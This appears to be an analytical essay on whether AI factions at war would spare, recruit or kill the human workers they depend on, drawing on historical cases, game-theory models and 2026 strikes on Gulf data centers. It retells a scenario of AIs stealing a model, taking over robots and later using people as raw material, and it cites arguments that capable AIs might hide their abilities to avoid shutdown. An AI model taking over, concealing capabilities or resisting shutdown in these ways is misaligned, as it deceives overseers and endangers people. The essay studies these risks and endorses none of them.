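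Good treatment can also outlast the need that produced it. In the old trading ports of India, Hindus and Muslims remained unusually peaceful long after the Muslims had lost their advantage in shipping. Laws and habits that people establish while AI still depends on them might last in the same way. But the two communities in the ports still lived side by side and could hurt each other. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the failure of one protection to weaken the others. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue.

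A state also depends on far more people than a data center does. Nearly everyone pays some tax or is related to a soldier, so a government loses something by harming almost any district. An AI faction that needed only chips and electricity would lose very little by abandoning a region with no mines, plants or engineers. Even if AI factions needed some people, that need would not automatically protect the population as broadly as the needs of states have.

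### The people who side with the winner

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a story about what might happen to people who back the winning AI faction. It is one of several they wrote to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they don't claim it is likely.

In the story, the law forbids highly capable AIs to act in public without human consent. Companies therefore let them work inside closed facilities, where they run businesses through human employees. Many of the employees know that robots could do their jobs if the law allowed it. Then an AI that runs a social media service steals a copy of one of the more capable systems, and together they take over the internet and many of the world's robots. A sizable minority of people accept the two AIs as their government. A world war follows between these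 people and those who don't accept the AIs, and the side with AI help wins.

The rulers give the survivors pleasant, entertaining lives while quietly building a robot economy that doesn't need people. Once it is running, they use the living world, including the remaining people, as raw material for new machines.

The allies in this story backed the winning side, but this only delayed their deaths. The harkis, by contrast, were killed by their enemies after their patron lost. The rulers here kill their supporters without hatred, because the supporters are made of useful matter and are no longer useful in any other way. A long record of loyalty therefore does not protect them.

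The employees in the closed facilities have work only because of a rule about consent. That kind of need can end as soon as the law changes or nobody can enforce it, whereas the need for a chip engineer lasts until something else can do the job. A worker's safety therefore depends on which kind of need he meets.

The survivors also don't notice that the robots are replacing them. An interpreter in Kabul could at least see that the Americans were leaving, but people who work for an AI might get no such warning. Mohseni argues that if people would shut down an AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI does better by hiding what it can do, and that under some conditions even a well-meaning one hides it. People would then learn little from testing it when they most need to know.

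A promise made early enough might help. Mohseni considers people who can still halt the change to a more independent AI but expect worse terms afterwards. They may halt it even if both sides could have gained from continuing, because the AI can't credibly promise to treat them well later. An army has the same problem with its guides, except that here the weaker party can refuse to go further. Whatever makes the promise binding has to be in place while people can still halt the change, and it has to hold an AI that may later be cleverer than whoever designed it.

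The story's main weakness is that it gives no particular reason why the rulers want so much material. They have won the war, and the survivors are no threat to them. If they were content with what they had, they could leave people alone.

### Would an AI that needs nobody leave people alone?

Barnett, whose 2024 essay Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who only want to live well would take few resources, and an AI with limited goals would gain almost nothing by taking what they have. History gives this view some support. Patrons committed many of their worst abuses, such as forcing people to work and moving whole villages, because they wanted something from the people they harmed.

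Mohseni accepts part of this. If the AI can get everything it wants without touching anything people have, then when it stops dealing with them they lose its benefits but are no worse off than before AI. The disagreement is about whether the AI would want what people have. If it did, it could harm them without starting a war, by outbidding them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same danger in an economy that looks prosperous, where food and housing become too expensive for people because machines can use the same resources more profitably.

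A population can shrink drastically without anyone wishing it harm. The United States, for example, lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The comparison with people isn't exact, because farmers decided whether their horses bred, whereas people don't need an AI's permission to have children, at least as long as they control their own land and food.

Much therefore depends on whether the AI's desire for resources has a limit. Mohseni compares AIs whose desire for resources grows with their abilities to those whose desire doesn't. In the cases that are hardest for people, where the AI is independent, strong in bargaining and able to do a lot of damage, the typical AI of the first kind has to put a weight of 0.98 on human welfare for people to be as well off as they were before AI. For the second kind, the figure is 0.51. These numbers depend on how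 one measures the two sides' welfare, but it makes sense that an AI that can always use more resources would have to care much more about people than one with modest wants.

Nobody knows whether the AIs in a future faction would want a lot of resources or only a limited amount. One reason to expect them to want a lot is that almost any open-ended goal is easier to reach with more resources. Competition is another, since a faction at war can use every power station it can get, whatever it would want in peacetime. But developers might succeed in building AIs with limited goals, and several factions might restrain one another.

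Barnett's argument also applies to the patron's enemies, although he was not writing about wars between AIs. If a faction's robots dig its copper and mend its power lines, a rival gains nothing by killing the miners and electricians who used to do that work. People who had been in danger mainly because of their jobs could be safer after losing them, provided the rival knew they had been replaced.

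## Would rival AI factions have reason to attack each other's human workers?

As long as people still do a faction's mining and repairs, a rival might gain by killing them. Any answer is an inference, because no AI factions exist and few people have written about this question. The closest work is about states that sabotage one another's AI projects, or about war between AI and humanity. Neither topic covers two AI factions that both depend on people.

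### Short wars and long ones

The denial value of a group of workers depends on how much output stops without them and how long their patron takes to replace them. It also depends on how long the war lasts, because output lost after the war can't affect who wins.

In the earlier example, a faction's chips fail at a rate of 2% a month. If a rival killed all the faction's chip makers and they couldn't be replaced, the faction would have about 11% less computing power on average over a one-year war. The rival could do nearly as much damage by knocking out a fifth of the faction's data centers for six months, which would cut average computing power by 10%. Over a five-year war, losing the chip makers would cut it by 42%, while the six-month outage would cut it by only 2%.

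Chip makers would therefore be poor targets in a short war but very good ones in a long war. Power station crews would be worth attacking in either, because the electricity could fail within weeks without them.

### People or machines

A rival that wants to cut a faction's output can attack machines instead of people. In the table below, only the entry for data centers draws on a recent attack. The others are rough estimates.

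| Target | Ease of attack | Time to replace | Effect on the faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Large, fixed and hard to hide | Months or longer | Immediate, unless other sites take over |
| Power stations and substations | Fixed and hard to hide | Weeks to years | Immediate once backup fuel runs out |
| Network cables | Long and hard to guard | Days to weeks | Often small, because data can take another route |
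| Chip plants | Few, fixed and delicate | Years | Slow, because existing chips keep working |
| Specialist engineers | Few, but able to move and hide | Years | Slow for chip makers, fast for some repair crews |
| Ordinary workers | Many and scattered | Days to months | Small, unless many stay away |

Machines usually look like a better target than workers. To stop the work of 10,000 electricians, an attacker would have to find them in hundreds of towns, and they could take shelter. Stopping an entire data center may only require hitting the one substation that feeds it.

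Specialists are a more attractive target if their faction has spare machines but few people who understand them. If 12 plants rely on the same 200 engineers, killing the engineers might do more harm than bombing any one plant. An attacker that has its own engineers and hopes to capture the plants undamaged also has a reason to kill the staff rather than bomb the plants.

Attacks on machines also make repair crews more valuable. Suppose a damaged site was producing 5 units a month, and a skilled crew can restart it in two months instead of 12. The crew would save its patron 50 units of output, so a rival could gain by killing the crew even if it had no reason to attack them before the site was damaged. Broken power lines could therefore protect electricians from their patron, as broken railways seem to have protected villagers in Belarus, but put the electricians in more danger from the patron's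 enemy.

### Strikes on data centers in the Gulf

Iran's attacks on commercial data centers in 2026 suggest how much an attacker can achieve without aiming at staff. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby drone strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, lost power, and water damage from firefighting, according to CBS News' *Amazon says drones hit 3 of its Middle East data centers*.

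Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones so that the region can survive losing one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, and banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service reported disruptions. The Associated Press report in WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the disruption as localized and limited, unlike the worldwide outages that software faults have caused. It adds that the sites' fences, guards and cameras were there to stop intruders, not missiles.

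Repairs took far longer than the first reports suggested. Amazon initially estimated that full recovery would take at least a day, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. Six months later, the damaged sites were still mostly offline, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. In mid-September, Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates, Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported. Some customers permanently lost data, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

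The March drones caused only part of this damage. Republic World's *Amazon Confirms Damage to AWS Centres in Dubai, Bahrain in 'Internal Memo'* describes a second disruption in Bahrain, which Amazon attributed to drone activity. In July, Iran claimed to have hit Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)). If that claim is true, anyone repairing the site was working in a place the attacker struck more than once.

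It is unclear what happened to the staff in March. Amazon said it was putting their safety first, but The Record noted that the company did not say whether any employees were injured.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Bahrain because Amazon handled American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. The Guards may not have deprived the US military of much, since an American contractor said classified work stays in separate facilities in the United States.

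On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the regional offices of 18 American companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. They accused the companies of providing AI and communications services that helped the United States and Israel find people to assassinate. The Guards said they would destroy company facilities in return for each further assassination, according to a CNN report carried by Ada Derana as *Iran threatens to target American tech firms if more leaders are killed* (2026). Business Standard's *IRGC threatens to strike Google, Apple, Meta offices over alleged espionage* reported that they also told employees to leave their workplaces at once and everyone living within a kilometer to evacuate. In late November the Greek news site iefimerida.gr described an AI-made video from an Iranian news agency that showed the offices of Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX exploding.

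The warning to employees could save lives, but it is also an easy way to stop work. If enough technicians stay at home, a data center may fail without anyone firing a missile. A company can do little to keep them at work except offer more pay, whereas an AI faction might lock them in.

These were cloud data centers, and a state attacked them for its own reasons, so the attacks are only a rough guide to a war between AI factions. They do suggest that a rival could knock out computing power for many months without attacking the staff. The Wall Street Journal notes that AI data centers tend to be much larger, which makes them easier targets, and cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt. Officials in the Emirates have discussed posting drone defenses nearby and building data centers underground, which might also protect workers on shift but not their families.

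### A proposal to deter AI projects with sabotage

Some strategists want states to threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain permanent dominance, or risk losing control of the AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close, and they expect that no state will try if every state knows this. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

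Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe steps a state could take against a rival. It would begin with spying, then secretly spoil the rival's training runs or make its chips fail more often. It would next launch open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, then physically attack the same places. The last step is wider war, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI. The researchers think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

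None of these steps calls for killing the people who build or run the AI. In the proposal, those people are sources of information, or insiders whom a state could recruit or blackmail into tampering with a model or a chip plant. This is some evidence that machines are the natural target. But the proposal is also meant to keep a conflict between states from escalating, and killing scientists would work against that. An AI faction already at war might not share that aim.

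Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building large data centers far from cities, which should protect bystanders if the data centers are attacked. But the technicians would still have to live nearby, and a small desert town next to a data center would contain almost nobody except the workers and their families, so an attacker could easily target them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the objection that projects may become very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missiles alone, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. Relying on missiles would also be worse for workers, because a strike could kill them, unlike sabotage of a training run. AI factions might be very good at protecting their own software, but they might be just as good at breaking into each other's.

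### Would a faction rather win workers over?

If a rival faction kills a technician, it deprives its enemy of his work. If it recruits him instead, it also gets the work for itself. Suppose depriving the enemy of his work is worth 10 to the rival and having it is worth 8. Killing him is then worth 10, and recruiting him is worth 18. But he would have to escape first, and a power station engineer is of little use without a power station. He might be worth more to the rival if he stayed where he was and quietly damaged the equipment.

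AI may be well suited to this kind of recruitment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments. There were 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

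| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, spent hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

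The AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. It made about 37 checkable claims in a normal conversation and 12 in a restricted one. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

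Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also become undetectable after about four and a half months.

Persuading these participants was very different from persuading an electrician to betray an armed patron. They were paid volunteers who risked a pound at most. Nobody argued the other side, whereas in a war the electrician's own patron could use an equally persuasive AI to keep him loyal. The patron might also control his phone or hold his children hostage. If people in civil wars mostly cooperate with whoever can reach them, as Kalyvas argues, a few good arguments may have little effect. But the rival may need the electrician to stay persuaded only briefly, because leaving a door unlocked takes a minute.

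Workers might suffer from a rival's attempts to turn them against their patron even if those attempts rarely worked. A patron that believed an enemy could turn a technician in 14 minutes would have good reason to cut off his messages and watch him constantly. An engineer with access to a power station could do enormous harm, so his patron might kill him on very weak evidence, as in the model by Kikuta and colleagues.

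### When one faction needs people less

Two factions that both need people might leave each other's workers alone for fear of retaliation. This restraint is likely to weaken once one of them needs people much less than the other.

Suppose factions A and B each produce 1 with their workers. Without them, A produces θ_A and B produces θ_B, where θ is the faction's AI independence. Each faction's chance of winning the war equals its share of their combined output, and victory is worth as much as the winner can still produce. If both spare the workers, each has a 50% chance of a prize worth 1, so each expects 0.5. If both kill the other's workers, A expects

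θ_A/(θ_A + θ_B) × θ_A

The table gives the results for some invented values.

| A's independence | B's independence | A's chance of winning | What A expects | What B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When A's independence is 0.8 and B's is 0.3, A expects to do better if both factions kill each other's workers than if both spare them. A would lose a fifth of its output, but B would lose much more. With B at 0.3, A begins to prefer killing at an independence of about 0.71, and this threshold falls to 0.5 if B depends on people completely. When both are at 0.8, however, both do better by sparing the workers. So a large gap in independence between the factions can be more dangerous for people than a moderate fall in both factions' need for them.

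B might foresee A's attack and strike first. Suppose A is at 0.4 now and will attack when it reaches 0.8. B would expect 0.13 if it attacked now and A retaliated, compared with 0.08 if it waited and A attacked. But if the war ended before A attacked, B would get the 0.5 that comes with restraint. B therefore does better to wait if it thinks the chance of that is above about 11%. It should usually hold back, even if it expects the restraint to fail eventually, because it would lose so much from retaliation.

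This changes if B thinks it can attack without retaliation. It would then expect 0.71 from attacking, compared with 0.5 from restraint. Either faction gains from killing the other's workers if its own survive, so only the fear of retaliation deters them. Anything that makes retaliation doubtful, such as an attack being hard to trace, puts the workers in danger.

The example leaves out the winner's chance to take over the loser's surviving workers, which would give each side a reason to spare them. B might also deter A by threatening something else A needs, such as its data centers. But that works only if B hasn't already attacked them, and in an all-out war B probably would have.

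Unequal dependence on human workers may affect the use of disease more than the use of any other weapon. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that biological weapons may have no effect on AI systems. An epidemic could therefore disable a rival's human workforce and leave its machines intact, but it would probably spread to the attacker's workers too. That would give a faction a strong reason not to start one, unless it could manage without human workers.

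### When factions would settle instead

Most disputes between powerful parties don't end in war, because war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Goldstein, a philosopher, uses this idea to ask whether AI and humanity would fight. Applying it to two AI factions extends it beyond that case.

If two sides are fighting over resources worth 1 and war would destroy 20% of them, a side with a 50% chance of winning expects to get 0.4 by fighting. When both sides have those odds, any division that gives each more than 0.4 is better for both than war. But if each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56, and no division can give both that much because it would take 1.12.

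Now suppose that war would also kill many of the workers on both sides, destroying half of what the factions want. Even with the same overconfidence, each faction expects only 0.35 from fighting, so a deal is possible again. If two factions both depend heavily on people, the danger to their workers could help prevent a war between them. The workers would be safer because those on both sides were at risk, like hostages whom two kings exchange.

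Goldstein thinks AI and humanity would often disagree about who would win a conflict. Test scores don't translate into chances of victory, the weapons would be new, and people don't understand how AI systems reach their decisions. Two AI factions might judge each other's strength more accurately, especially if they were copies of the same model. But a faction that relied on secret ways into its rival's computers couldn't prove its strength without showing the rival what to fix.

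Even if rival factions agreed about their chances of winning, one that was losing ground might fight now rather than trust a deal to last. Goldstein notes that gradual changes in power are easier to bargain over than sudden ones. A faction's dependence on human workers could fall within days if it already had millions of robots and needed only better software to make them competent electricians. The change would be slower if factories still had to build the robots.

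The factions could try to prevent this by agreeing to limit the robots that do repair work, so that both still need people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a precedent from 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable. A limit on repair robots would be hard to verify, because satellites can be used to count missile sites but not to tell whether a warehouse robot has learned to repair an electrical transformer.

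If war came anyway, the factions might still agree to limit it. In an example Goldstein gives, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side does better by showing restraint only if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same.

Without a treaty, each side needs an obvious limit that it can expect the other to respect. Goldstein worries that AI and humanity would lack such limits, because AI has no civilians or cities that people could offer to spare. Two AI factions that both employed people would each have human workers to protect. "Do not kill workers" is a simple rule, but the workers would be inside the power stations and data centers that each side most wants to destroy. A faction that bombed a plant with 40 people inside could claim that its target was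 the plant, not the workers.

### How this would differ from past wars

The most hopeful difference may be that an AI faction, unlike many human enemies, might not want revenge. Algerians killed harkis whose work for France was over, but an AI faction might see no point in punishing a retired electrician who had worked for its rival. It might still punish such people to deter others from helping its enemies, if it expected to fight again. The people on the winning side could also want revenge, and the faction might let them take it if it lost nothing by doing so. A rival's lack of hatred would also do little to protect workers while their work was still worth stopping.

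AI factions would probably be much better than past armies at finding out who worked for whom. An AI could compare payrolls, phone locations and camera images without relying on informants. A cook or cleaner might then be safer, because the attacker would know killing them achieved little, but the few engineers whose work mattered would find it very hard to hide. Their patron could fill its records with false names, but an attacker that no longer trusted the records might go back to bombing whole towns.

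Workers would have less time to react if AI factions made decisions quickly. Many Kikuyu had months to decide whether to join the Home Guard. Iran's Guards gave the employees of American companies about a day's warning. A faction that made decisions in seconds might give none, and its drones could cross a border before a family could pack and leave. Goldstein warns that faster decisions also bring more mistakes.

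People who served neither faction could suffer most from attacks on machines. Power stations that feed data centers often supply homes and hospitals too, and many data centers are in or near cities. A faction has a reason to avoid killing its rival's workers if the rival can kill the faction's own workers in return, but nobody would have the same reason to retaliate for a town that worked for neither.
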